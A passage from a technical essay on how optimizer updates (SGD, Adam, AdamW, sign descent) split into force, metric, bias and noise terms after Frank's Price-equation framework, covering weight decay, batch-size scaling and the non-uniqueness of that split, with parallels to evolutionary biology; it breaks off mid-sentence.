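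Adam's steps can exceed $\eta$. When a weight receives a gradient after a long time without one, the default settings produce a step of about $3.2\eta$. In their proof, Xie and Li therefore bound the average step instead of each one. For a finite run with a constant learning rate, their bound is close to $1/\lambda$ if $u = s$ or if $\eta\lambda$ is much smaller than $1-s$.

They tested this on a two-layer language model, using all the data in every step and setting $\lambda$ to 1 or 2. The largest weight fell to the predicted limit when $u$ and $s$ were both 0.99, when both were 0.999, and when $u$ was 0.9 and $s$ was 0.95. It stayed above the limit with the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, but the theory's guarantee didn't apply in that case, because $1-s$ was 0.001 and $\eta\lambda$ was at least 0.003. The prediction could have failed, but it comes from analysing the update rule and doesn't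 depend on whether decay is classed as force or bias.

Xie and Li expect weights to stay well below the limit when mini-batch noise is large, because noise enlarges $v$ but not the average gradient. In the second row of the table, random errors of about 0.1 in the gradient would keep $\sqrt{v}$ close to 0.1. The weight would then settle near 2.5, between the 0.45 it reaches under the penalty and the 5 it reaches without noise. With heavy noise, $v$ is nearly constant, so AdamW acts much like the earlier weighted penalty, and weakly useful weights shrink again.

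### Weight decay in language-model training

AdamW's update has the form of a running average. Writing $a_t$ for Adam's step before multiplication by $\eta$,

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t + \eta\lambda\,\frac{a_t}{\lambda}$$

The weights are therefore an average of past updates, each divided by $\lambda$, over roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ that is 10,000 steps, and an update from that long ago counts about 37% as much as the latest one. Wang and Aitchison, who proposed this description, trained two image classifiers and a small language model on data sets of different sizes. They found that the best averaging time, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same. More data means more steps per pass, so the best $\lambda$ was lower for larger data sets.

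The rule changes when a model sees its data only about once, as most language models do. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) measured the averaging time as a share of the whole run while varying model size, data and batch size. The best share was close to the entire run at one token per parameter, and it fell roughly with the square root of tokens per parameter. Training the same model on four times as much data thus halves the best share and, at the same batch size and learning rate, halves the best $\lambda$. The rule also held for larger runs that they hadn't used to fit it, one of which took about 1,000 times the computation of a small run used for comparison. They acknowledge a formal weakness in the averaging picture, which treats the updates as given although each update depends on the weights that earlier ones produced.

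Developers commonly leave $\lambda$ at 0.1, according to Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. Their experiments and those of Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, suggest that this is often too low:

| Training | $\lambda$ with the lowest validation loss |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter, models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters (Han and colleagues) | 0.5 to 1.0 |
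| 140 tokens per parameter, 1 billion parameters (Han and colleagues) | 0.1 |
| 200 million tokens repeated 8 or 16 times, 0.15 to 1.4 billion parameters (Kim and colleagues) | 0.8 to 3.2 |

In the experiments with repeated data, decay clearly limits overfitting. Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than their 600-million-parameter model when decay was not retuned, but every increase in size helped once it was. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also found that the best $\lambda$ rises as more computation is used on a fixed amount of data. With abundant data, however, it found that stronger decay was worse at every budget, which seems to conflict with the first row of the table. The studies may not be comparable on $\lambda$ alone, because the averaging time also depends on the learning rate, and the fraction of the run it covers depends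 on the number of steps.

The weight decay that gives the lowest loss before fine-tuning isn't always the best choice. After Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on six sets of reasoning tasks, the best were those trained with $\lambda = 1.0$ at 20 tokens per parameter and $\lambda = 0.3$ at 140. Some of these had a higher loss before fine-tuning than models they later outperformed.

Researchers also dispute how weight decay helps. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and works by changing the course of training. In language models that see their data about once, they find that it acts like a different learning rate and keeps training stable in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format.

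D'Angelo and colleagues' evidence from image classifiers bears on whether to assign weight decay to the force or the bias. They trained networks by SGD with the same $\lambda$ but different initial learning rates. By the end, the networks had the same training loss and weight size, and therefore the same penalized performance, but different test error. The peak of penalized performance doesn't explain decay's benefit here, as treating decay as part of the force would suggest it should. Treating decay as bias explains no more, because it gives the same steps under SGD. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the difference in test error to gradient noise, which decay sustains by stopping the weights from growing.

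Kim and colleagues show that models trained on scarce data need strong weight decay to avoid overfitting, however the decay works, so "never" is still too strong as practical advice.

### Penalties toward a reference model

Someone who fine-tunes a model often wants it to stay close to the original, or reference, model. Frank's "prior value" can cover this if the reference parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ take the place of zero:

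$$\gamma = -\eta\lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

The corresponding penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$. SGD again gives the same step for both, and Adam gives the hundredfold difference, now for two weights equally far from their reference values. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls the weights toward zero, and so away from the reference model, even at the start of fine-tuning, when the pull toward the reference is still zero.

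A penalty can instead measure how much the model's output probabilities have changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. For small changes, subtracting $\lambda$ times this divergence from performance adds $-\lambda F(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ to the force, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix at the reference. One could also compute the penalty's gradient separately and apply it outside Adam's metric, as AdamW does with weight decay.

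The earlier result about resting points is a reason to put the penalty in the force here. The penalty then sets a fixed trade-off between doing the new task well and changing the model's outputs, and the metric affects only how quickly training reaches the resting point. If the penalty were a bias instead, the same coefficient would allow larger departures in parameters with small gradients than in parameters with large ones, so $\lambda$ alone would no longer determine how much change the designer accepts.

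## Assigning noise

Frank usually writes the noise term $\xi$ as

$$\xi = \sqrt{D}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $D$ is the covariance matrix of $\xi$, which determines how much each parameter fluctuates and which parameters fluctuate together. The form allows any $D$, so we learn little by classifying part of an update as noise until we know its covariance.

### Three covariances

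In a finite population, the average trait changes at random even when all parents have the same expected number of offspring, because some happen to leave more than others. The covariance of this drift is the covariance of the inherited traits divided by the effective population size $N_e$, the size of an idealized population that would drift as much. For the earlier beaks, with variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, an $N_e$ of 25 gives drift with variances of 0.08 and 0.04 and a covariance of 0.04, so length and depth tend to drift together, as they did under selection.

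Biologists use this formula routinely. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* uses it to simulate drift, also with an $N_e$ of 25. Over $t$ generations the covariance of the drift grows to $t/N_e$ times that of the traits, so populations that have diverged only by drift should differ most in the traits that vary most within each population. *Skull variation in Afro-Eurasian monkeys* uses that expectation to look for signs of selection.

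Langevin search adds artificial noise to each step:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta M\,\nabla U + \sqrt{2\eta M}\,\epsilon$$

From here on, $M$ excludes the step size for both Langevin search and mini-batch training.

Mini-batch noise enters earlier, as an error $e$ in the gradient, and the optimizer rescales it along with everything else. The step is $\eta M(\nabla U + e)$, so $\xi = \eta M e$. (Frank's formula for SGD puts $\xi$ inside the bracket, where $\eta$ still multiplies it, so it isn't the $\xi$ of his general form.)

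| Source of noise | Covariance of $\xi$ | Proportional to the metric? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | $M/N_e$ | Yes |
| Langevin search | $2\eta M$ | Yes |
| Mini-batches | $\eta^2 MSM$ | Only if $S$ is proportional to $M^{-1}$ |

$S$ is the covariance of the mini-batch gradients. If the examples are drawn with replacement, it equals the single-example gradient covariance divided by the batch size (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*).

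With Adam, the third row can differ greatly from the other two. Suppose the gradients of two parameters are almost pure noise, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Adam's metric is then about 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second, a hundredfold difference, but both parameters receive noise with the same variance, $\eta^2$ per step.

### When noisy training samples from a known distribution

The factor of $2\eta$ in Langevin noise has a purpose. If $M$ is constant and $\eta$ is small, the parameters eventually visit each point in proportion to $e^U$, whatever $M$ is. In the canyon, with curvatures of 100 and 1, they settle into a cloud around the peak with variances of 0.01 and 1. Increasing the metric in one direction strengthens both the pull towards the peak and the noise, and the two effects cancel. When $U$ is the logarithm of a Bayesian posterior, the run therefore produces samples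 from that posterior. (A metric that varies from place to place needs a correction, which the general formula for samplers includes.)

Mini-batch training can do the same only if its noise also has the shape of the metric:

$$\eta^2 MSM = 2T\eta M, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = \frac{2T}{\eta}\,M^{-1}$$

The parameters then visit points in proportion to $e^{U/T}$, where the constant $T$ acts as a temperature. Otherwise, knowing the performance surface isn't enough to know where the parameters spend their time. The table gives the variances at which they settle in the canyon, in units of $\eta/2$, for small $\eta$ and no momentum:

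| Variance of the gradient noise (steep, shallow) | SGD (steep, shallow) | Adam when noise dominates (steep, shallow) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.01, 1 | 0.01, 1 |
| 100, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.1, 1 |
| 10,000, 1 | 100, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the first row matches $e^{U/T}$. In the second, noise is proportional to curvature, which happens when the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model's probabilities match the data. In the third, noise is proportional to the square of curvature. This happens when every training example has its own peak and these peaks scatter equally in all directions, as in a test problem in *Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2017). SGD then wanders most in the steep direction, where it would wander least under $e^{U/T}$.

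Newton's metric corrects the variances in the second row. With $M = K^{-1}$ and $S$ proportional to $K$, the product $MSM$ is again proportional to $K^{-1}$, and the variances return to a ratio of 0.01 to 1. But a network that fits every training example perfectly usually has no gradient noise, because every example's gradient is zero, so its parameters stay fixed instead of sampling a distribution.

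### Random fitness can change the average direction

To separate luck from selection, which the Price equation counts together, Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, treats reproduction as something that hasn't happened yet. Let $\Omega$ be an individual's number of descendants divided by the population's average, and $\delta$ the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. Both are random, and hats mark expected values. If the population doesn't die out, the expected change is

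$$\mathrm{E}(\Delta\bar\theta) = \mathrm{Cov}(\theta,\hat\Omega) + \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\delta,\hat\Omega) + \overline{\mathrm{Cov}_i(\delta,\Omega)} + \overline{\hat\delta}$$

The first, second and fourth terms correspond to $Mf$, $C\beta$ and $\gamma$. The third has no counterpart in Price's formula and measures whether the *same* individual would have different offspring if it happened to have more of them.

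Suppose every bird has a 12 mm beak. Each raises either one chick that grows a 12 mm beak or three underfed chicks that grow 11 mm beaks, with equal probability. In a large population the chicks' beaks average 11.25 mm, 0.75 mm less than their parents'. The plain average of $\delta$ accounts for 0.5 mm of the decrease, and the third term accounts for the other 0.25 mm. No bird was fitter than another beforehand, so luck caused all of that 0.25 mm. Applied after breeding, the Price equation would assign it to $C\beta$.

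Luck can also produce a trend when offspring match their parents exactly. Suppose one bird, with a trait value of 1, always leaves one chick, and another, with a trait value of 0, leaves none or two with equal probability. If the second bird leaves none, the average trait rises from 0.5 to 1. If it leaves two, the average falls only to 0.33, because its chicks also enlarge the population, which reduces each chick's share of it. The expected change in the average is +0.17, although both birds leave one chick on average.

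Rice shows that populations generally tend towards traits with less variable fitness in this way, apart from effects of higher moments. When individuals' luck is independent, the tendency shrinks as the population grows. With 100 birds of each kind, the expected change is about 0.00125 per generation, compared with random scatter of about 0.025. If the variation comes from good and bad years that affect all birds of one kind together, the tendency persists in large populations. In *A stochastic field theory for the evolution of quantitative traits*, Bhat (2024) reaches a compatible result using a different method. The equations reduce to the Price equation for infinite populations and include both drift and "noise-induced selection" for finite ones.

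Defining $\xi$ as the departure from the expected change makes its mean zero, but the other terms must then include the average effects of the noise. For the two birds, $f$ therefore has to be the slope of expected *relative* fitness, which is nonzero even though the slope of expected offspring number is zero.

### Noise in both the force and the metric

Adam has a similar problem, because it builds its metric from the same noisy gradients it rescales. Suppose the gradient of performance for one parameter is +10 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is +0.1, so the parameter should increase, and SGD increases it by $0.1\eta$ per step on average. An optimizer that uses only the gradient's sign moves it by $+\eta$ a tenth of the time and by $-\eta$ otherwise, an average of $-0.8\eta$, which lowers performance.

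The sign rule is $Mf$ with a metric of $1/|g|$, whose mean is 0.91. Multiplying the mean metric by the mean gradient gives $+0.091\eta$. The remaining $-0.891\eta$ comes from the covariance between metric and gradient, since the metric is ten times smaller when the gradient is +10. This covariance term opposes the true gradient, so it isn't the force, and its mean isn't zero, so it can't go in $\xi$. By Frank's definition it must be bias, although the optimizer has no momentum or weight decay and the effect comes entirely from mini-batch noise.

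Balles and Hennig rewrote Adam in a way that helps here. They showed that each step is the sign of the running average $m_t$, shortened by a factor that depends on the noise:

$$\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(m_t)}{\sqrt{1+r_t}}, \qquad r_t = \frac{v_t - m_t^2}{m_t^2}$$

The ratio $r_t$ estimates the variance of the gradient relative to its squared mean. If $\rho$ is the probability that a noisy gradient has the right sign, the best factor by which to shorten a sign step is $2\rho-1$. For Gaussian noise, this factor is very close to Adam's.

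In the example, $\rho$ is 0.1, so the best factor, $2\rho-1$, is −0.8, which reverses the step. For a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, the factor would be +0.024. Balles and Hennig assume a Gaussian gradient, which has the right sign at least half of the time, so their analysis of the factor excludes this example. They justify the assumption by noting that a mini-batch gradient is an average of many gradients from single data points, and that this average tends towards a Gaussian as the batch grows.

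That takes many gradients when the noise is this lopsided. Averaging 10 such gradients before taking the sign gives an average sign of +0.30, because one +10 outweighs nine −1s. Averaging 12 gives −0.32, because one +10 does not outweigh eleven −1s. With 1,000, it is about +0.68, close to the Gaussian prediction.

The direction of Adam's average step also depends on the length of its memory. With $s = 0.999$, $\sqrt{v}$ stays near 3.3 whatever the current gradient, so the metric is nearly independent of the current error. Without momentum, the average step is then $+0.03\eta$, which is in the right direction. With $s = 0.95$, a gradient of +10 raises $\sqrt{v}$ enough to noticeably shorten the resulting step, and the average step is slightly negative.

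### Exploration and training without noise

Frank says that noise "enables exploration". In his account, gradient descent on the full data often gets trapped at a local optimum, and mini-batch noise helps it escape. He expects noise to help most where the gradient and the curvature are both small.

Frank says that exploration helps most in flat directions. Langevin noise fits this description if the metric is inverse curvature, because the noise is then largest in those directions. Mini-batch noise may not fit, because it is weakest in flat directions if it is proportional to curvature.

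The time needed to cross a dip in performance also depends on the amount of noise, growing roughly as $e^{d/T}$ for a dip of depth $d$. For SGD with gradient noise of variance 1 in every direction, $T$ is $\eta/2$. A dip of 0.01 then multiplies the waiting time by about 7 at $\eta = 0.01$, and by about 485 million at $\eta = 0.001$. Noise can therefore carry the parameters over shallow dips in a realistic time, but not over deep ones.

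If noise frees SGD from traps, removing it should leave the training loss higher. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, trained networks on two image tasks and three language tasks, with batches ranging from small ones to the whole data set, which has no sampling noise. They tuned the step size separately for each batch size and ran each setting with three random seeds. On the language tasks, SGD's training loss after a given number of steps was about the same across most batch sizes. On two of the language tasks, SGD finished with a higher loss with full batches than with small ones, but it had also taken far fewer steps.

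These results concern training loss, and noise might still lead to solutions that do better on new data. Kunstner and colleagues, citing Geiping and colleagues (2022), say that large-batch training needs extra tuning and regularization to do well on new data. This suggests that noise has some benefit for performance on new data, but that other methods can provide at least part of it.

### Noise and Adam's advantage over SGD

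These experiments were mainly meant to find out why Adam beats SGD by so much on language tasks. One explanation was that gradient errors in language models are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a Gaussian. A single huge error can push SGD far in the wrong direction, while Adam's scaling limits its effect. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink as batches grow.

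Kunstner and colleagues found the opposite. The gap between SGD and Adam persisted in full-batch training and grew on some problems, because Adam gained more than SGD from less noisy gradients. Sign descent gained even more. With small batches it was sometimes worse than plain SGD, but with the full data and momentum it closed most of the gap. Batch size matters so much to sign descent because, as in the example above, the sign of a single gradient can be wrong most of the time even though the sign of the full gradient is always right.

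Other experiments also suggest that the sign accounts for more of Adam's behaviour than the noise-dependent factor does. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) finds that two variants of Adam based on Balles and Hennig's formula perform very similarly to the original. But using the sign doesn't always help. On simulated problems with 100 parameters, Balles and Hennig found that sign descent clearly beat SGD when curvature varied widely and the steep directions lined up with individual parameters. When they rotated the same problem at random, the two methods did about equally well.

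Noise can still determine which of two metrics is better, even though it isn't the main cause of the gap between Adam and SGD. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compares five optimizers, each tuned separately at every batch size, by training a language model on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP, which rescales the gradients of whole weight matrices, had the lowest loss at batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million it had the third-lowest loss, 0.021 higher than that of Shampoo, a related method.

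They proved that such a reversal can happen even with perfect tuning, using a problem with one flat, noisy direction and one steep, noiseless direction. Newton's method moves quickly along the flat direction because it divides the gradient by a small curvature, but it also divides the noise by that curvature. With a curvature of 0.01, the noise variance grows by a factor of 10,000. SGD can therefore do better with small batches, and Newton's method with large ones. Frank's argument for inverse curvature leaves out $S$, so it doesn't account for this added noise.

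### The square-root rule for batch size

Suppose a developer multiplies the batch size by $\kappa$ and trains on the same total amount of data, so that the number of steps falls from $k$ to $k/\kappa$. A model of the noise predicts how the learning rate should change, and experiments can test that prediction.

Let the gradient have a constant mean $\bar g$ and a mini-batch variance of $\sigma^2$. Over $k$ steps, SGD moves the parameter by $k\eta\bar g$ on average, with a variance of $k\eta^2\sigma^2$. A batch $\kappa$ times as large divides $\sigma^2$ by $\kappa$ and covers the same number of examples in $k/\kappa$ steps, so multiplying $\eta$ by $\kappa$ keeps both the average movement and its variance the same. For Adam, when the noise is much larger than the mean gradient, $\sqrt{v}$ is about $\sigma$. The average movement over $k$ steps is then $k\eta\bar g/\sigma$, with a variance of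 $k\eta^2$, and keeping both the same requires multiplying $\eta$ by $\sqrt{\kappa}$. If the batch is four times as large, the learning rate should therefore be four times as high under SGD and twice as high under Adam.

Malladi and colleagues derived this rule for realistic losses by approximating Adam with a stochastic differential equation, which describes random motion in continuous time. Their proof assumes smooth losses, noise that dominates the gradient, and limits on extreme errors. The full rule also multiplies $1-u$ and $1-s$ by $\kappa$ and divides $c$ by $\sqrt{\kappa}$. If $u$ starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.6 when the batch is four times as large and to zero when it is ten times as large, so the rule can't be used for larger increases from that setting.

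In tests of the rule, the performance of two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 differed by at most 3% between batches of 256 and 8,192. In larger experiments, small and large batches gave test accuracies within 1.5% of each other on ImageNet and perplexities (a measure of prediction error) within 0.5 on two language models. The rule's prediction could have failed. It doesn't follow from the decomposition alone, because the derivation also needs two facts that a general $\xi$ leaves out, namely that gradient noise falls as batches grow and that Adam's metric rises in response.

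Dang and colleagues, including the lead author of the 2022 work, found that no such rule holds in every setting. They tested 216 rules on a language model and 648 on an image classifier, using Muon for the weight matrices and AdamW for the other parameters, so this was only partly a test of the Adam rule. Square-root scaling of both learning rates worked best for the classifier. It also worked best for the language model when the batch grew from 128,000 tokens to 256,000 or 512,000, but at 1 and 2 million tokens, leaving the learning rates unchanged and increasing weight decay worked better. The best overall rule in each setting left the momentum factors unchanged, contrary to the 2022 rule.

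Part of the explanation is that noise doesn't dominate in every direction. For Gaussian noise, the average sign of the gradient is $\mathrm{erf}(q/\sqrt{2})$, where $q$ is the mean gradient divided by its standard deviation and erf is the error function. Making the batch four times as large doubles $q$:

| $q$ before and after | Average sign before and after | Change in $\eta$ that keeps progress per example the same |
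|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.08, 0.16 | × 2 |
| 2, 4 | 0.954, 1.000 | × 3.8 |

In the second row, the sign was already reliable, so cleaner gradients hardly lengthen the average step. The learning rate therefore has to make up for almost all the lost steps, and a single learning rate can't suit both directions.

To test whether this matters in a real model, Dang and colleagues took checkpoints from a language-model run and increased the batch size sixteenfold, with square-root scaling. Loss was higher than when they continued with small batches. They then kept small-batch updates only in the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, that were steepest after accounting for Muon's rescaling. For checkpoints from the first 9,000 steps, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss, while keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. The benefit disappeared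 for checkpoints near the end of training, when the learning rate was falling. Dang and colleagues suggest this may be because they chose the directions by curvature alone and ignored how gradient noise differed among them.

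## Checking whether the assignment is unique

Reproducing an optimizer's step is a weak test of an assignment, because many different metrics and biases produce the same step.

### One step, many metrics

Take two parameters, a force of $f = (1, 0)$ and a step of $d = (1, 1)$. The optimizer moved the second parameter although the current slope gave no reason to. With $M = I$, the force accounts for (1, 0) and the bias for the remaining (0, 1). But another metric gives the whole step without any bias:

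$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is positive definite. It makes the second parameter's move a correlated response, like beaks that get deeper because selection favours longer ones.

The same trick works for any step with $f^\top d > 0$, which means any step that would raise performance if it were short enough:

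$$M = \frac{dd^\top}{f^\top d} + \left(I - \frac{ff^\top}{f^\top f}\right)$$

The fraction maps $f$ to $d$ and the bracket maps $f$ to zero, so $Mf = d$. For any nonzero vector $x$, $x^\top M x$ is the sum of two nonnegative terms. The bracket's term is zero only if $x$ is parallel to $f$, and then the fraction's term is positive, so $M$ is positive definite.

If $f^\top d$ is zero or negative, no positive definite metric $M$ can produce the step by itself, so part of the step must be bias. In the momentum example, on the first step after the gradient flipped, the gradient was −1 and the step was +0.08. $Mf$ is negative there for every $M$, so the bias must be more than 0.08. The only restriction is that $f^\top d$ must be positive if the form has no bias term. With a bias term, any $M$ fits any step, because $b$ can be set to $d - Mf$.

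The assignment is still not unique if $M$ is restricted to a diagonal matrix, as Frank does for Adam, because each parameter then has one known step and two unknowns, its scaling and its bias. For a million parameters, a full symmetric $M$ has about 500 billion separate entries, while one step gives only a million equations.

The two explanations of the step (1, 1) can give different steps when the force changes. If the force doubles to (2, 0), the metric without bias gives (2, 2), while $M = I$ with a fixed bias gives (2, 1). A second step can therefore distinguish them, but only if the metric and bias haven't changed between steps.

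### A theorem for every rule that improves performance

In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) proved a general version of this result. They use "natural gradient descent" to mean any positive definite matrix times the gradient, which is much broader than Amari's method of using the Fisher matrix.

The simplest case is continuous motion along which performance always rises. Shoji and colleagues write the metric as the inverse of Frank's $M$, but their proof works in either direction. In Frank's notation, every metric that gives the step without bias has the form

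$$M = \frac{dd^\top}{f^\top d} + \sum_i v_i v_i^\top$$

where the vectors $v_i$ span the directions at right angles to $f$. In the two-parameter example, this leaves only the bottom-right entry free, and it can be any number above 1.

They also found which of these metrics distorts space least, in the sense of having the smallest ratio between its largest and smallest stretching factors. If $\psi$ is the angle between the force and the step, that ratio is

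$$\frac{1 + |\sin\psi|}{1 - |\sin\psi|}$$

In the example, the angle is 45 degrees, the best bottom-right entry is 3 and the ratio is 5.8. Always choosing this metric would make the answer unique. But it would also set the bias to zero whenever $f^\top d > 0$, so it couldn't separate momentum or weight decay from the force.

The theorem also covers rules that sometimes make performance worse, as long as the loss is always lower after some fixed number of steps. Suppose successive losses are 10, 11, 9, 10, 8 and 9. The loss rises every other step, but it is always lower two steps later. The averages of neighbouring losses are 10.5, 10, 9.5, 9 and 8.5, so they fall at every step. Shoji and colleagues apply the theorem to the average instead of the loss.

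This changes the force as well as the metric. The average depends on where the optimizer goes next, so its gradient generally differs from $g_t$. In the momentum example, if the gradient stays at −1, performance takes 14 steps to return to its level at the flip, so the average would have to cover at least 14 steps. The resulting formula is valid, but its force is no longer the current gradient of performance that Frank uses.

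Finite steps add another condition, because a long step can improve performance while going against the gradient. Take $U = -(\theta^2-1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta$. At $\theta = 0.5$ the gradient is +1, but a step of −1.5 crosses to the higher of two peaks and raises $U$ from −0.81 to 0.5. No positive metric turns +1 into −1.5. Shoji and colleagues handle such steps with a "discrete gradient", a vector whose product with the step equals the actual change in the loss. For performance in this example, the discrete gradient is the average slope along the step, −0.875, and multiplying it by a metric of 1.71 gives the step of −1.5. To recover the ordinary gradient, Shoji and colleagues need a learning rate below a limit that depends on how strongly the loss curves downward. Convex losses never curve downward, so they need no such limit.

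For random updates, the theorem covers only the average step, and only if the learning rate is small enough and the loss falls on average. It doesn't cover the sign rule with lopsided gradients from the discussion of noise, whose average step was $-0.8\eta$ although the average gradient was +0.1. That rule therefore needs a bias.

Shoji and colleagues include momentum by adding the velocity to the state. On the steady slope from earlier, one step changes the position by 0.1 and leaves the velocity unchanged. A diagonal metric with entries 0.1 and 1 accounts for this step with no bias. The earlier assignment for the same enlarged state had a force contribution of (0.01, 0.1) and a bias of (0.09, −0.1), which add up to the same step.

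In one experiment, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits using feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random connections instead of the network's own weights. The network's average loss fell, and they calculated a metric for the method. They conclude from the theory that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. However, they calculated the metric from the update and the gradient once both were known, and the same formula works for any update that improves performance. Finding a metric for feedback alignment therefore shows only that the method improves performance.

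### Requirements that could fix the split

We could require the optimizer to set $M$ and $b$ before it receives the current gradient, and require $Mf + b$ to give the right step for every possible gradient. Then only one split works. The bias $b$ is the step the optimizer would take if the gradient were zero, and the metric $M$ is how much the step changes per unit of gradient.

For Polyak's method this gives a metric of $\eta(1-u)$ and puts the old gradients in the bias, as Frank does. It also puts AdamW's decay in the bias. It doesn't determine what counts as performance, so an L2 penalty can still be part of the force under SGD.

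Adam doesn't quite meet this requirement, because $v_t$ includes the current squared gradient. The table shows its step, in units of $\eta$, when $v_{t-1} = 1$, without momentum and ignoring $c$:

| Current gradient | Metric fixed in advance | Adam, $s = 0.999$ | Adam, $s = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 4.5 |

The metric is almost fixed in advance when $s = 0.999$, unless the gradient is unusually large, but not when $s = 0.95$. An optimizer that divided by $\sqrt{v_{t-1}}$ instead of $\sqrt{v_t}$ would meet the requirement exactly. If its mini-batches were independent, it would also avoid the covariance between metric and gradient that made the average step point the wrong way in the lopsided example.

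The two ways of assigning the terms disagree completely for the sign rule, which is Adam without averaging. The rule's step is $\eta$ for every positive gradient, so a small change in the gradient doesn't change the step. If the metric is defined by how much the step changes with the gradient, it is zero and the whole step is bias. Frank's algebra instead gives a metric of $\eta/|g|$ and no bias.

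Another requirement is that someone measures the metric independently of the step. This works well for populations. In the earlier beak example, length and depth covaried, and selection on length alone changed the averages by (1, 0.5). If the chicks' beaks are also 0.5 shallower than their parents', the total change is (1, 0). A metric with variances of 2 and 0.5 and no covariance gives the same total without any bias:

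$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A biologist can reject this explanation by measuring the parents, because length and depth do covary among them.

Adam has no obvious counterpart to that measurement. The covariance of a single network's parameters is zero, so the entire step would count as bias. We can measure curvature instead, and choosing it as the metric makes the split unique. But at (0.1, 1) in the canyon, Newton's step was 0.1 and 1, whereas Adam's was 0.1 in both parameters with $\eta = 0.1$. The bias would then have to be a pull of 0.9 away from the peak in the second parameter, and nothing in Adam's code corresponds to such a pull.

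A third candidate is that changing the coordinates shouldn't change the step. If we replace $\theta$ by $A\theta$, for some invertible matrix $A$, the rule for computing the metric has to give $AMA^\top$ in the new coordinates. Frank counts this among the advantages of the Fisher metric, and notes that the local Hessian can fail when the coordinates change. (It fails for curved changes of coordinates, but not for linear ones like $A$.)

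Adam is not invariant even under rotations of the coordinates. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). Without averaging, Adam moves by $(\eta, \eta)$. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41), and Adam moves by $(\eta, -\eta)$. In the original coordinates, that move is $(1.41\eta, 0)$, so the second parameter does not change. Requiring strict invariance would therefore rule out Adam's metric altogether, instead of selecting one way to split its step.

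Nor is invariance enough for populations. The metric without bias in the beak example comes from the formula

$$M = \frac{dd^\top}{f^\top d} + V - \frac{Vff^\top V}{f^\top V f}$$

where $V$ is the measured covariance matrix. This $M$ transforms correctly under every linear change of coordinates, yet it hides the bias just as before. Only the measurement rules it out.

The timing requirement suits optimizers best of the three, because anyone can check it against the code. But it makes Adam only approximately a case of $Mf + b$, and the approximation gets worse as $s$ gets smaller.

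### What the Price equation can explain

Biologists and philosophers have a similar dispute about the Price equation. Frank accepts that his decomposition is, to begin with, only notation, but he values it for the insight and unity it brings to separate fields. Gardner defends the equation similarly, as a general theory of selection more than a means of prediction.

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, argues that the equation has lost its connection to the statistics its terms come from. Frank's derivation fits a straight line to fitness, but the equation doesn't guarantee that a straight line is the right model. Van Veelen derives a Generalized Price equation, which gives a separate Price-like equation for every statistical model with a constant and a linear term. These equations are all identities, so they hold for any data, but their coefficients are meaningful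 only if the model behind them is right.

In the three-variant population with fitnesses of 0.5, 1.25 and 1, the straight line had a slope of 0.25 and gave a change of 0.125. A quadratic model fits the fitnesses exactly:

$$w = -1.25 + 2.25\,\theta - 0.5\,\theta^2$$

It gives the same change, because $2.25 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.125$, where the final 2 is the covariance of $\theta^2$ and $\theta$. We therefore can't tell from this generation which model is right.

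The next generation can distinguish the straight line from the quadratic. If offspring match their parents and each variant keeps its fitness, the frequencies become 1/8, 5/8 and 1/4. The slope of the straight line falls to 0.14, although the effect of the trait on fitness hasn't changed. The quadratic coefficients stay at 2.25 and −0.5. Van Veelen proposes, as a sign of a well-specified model, that the quantities we treat as constants don't change with the make-up of the parent population.

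His test carries over to optimizers. Suppose the optimizer in the opening example really has $M = I$ and a constant bias of (0, 1). With forces of (1, 0) and (2, 0), the recipe for a metric without bias gives

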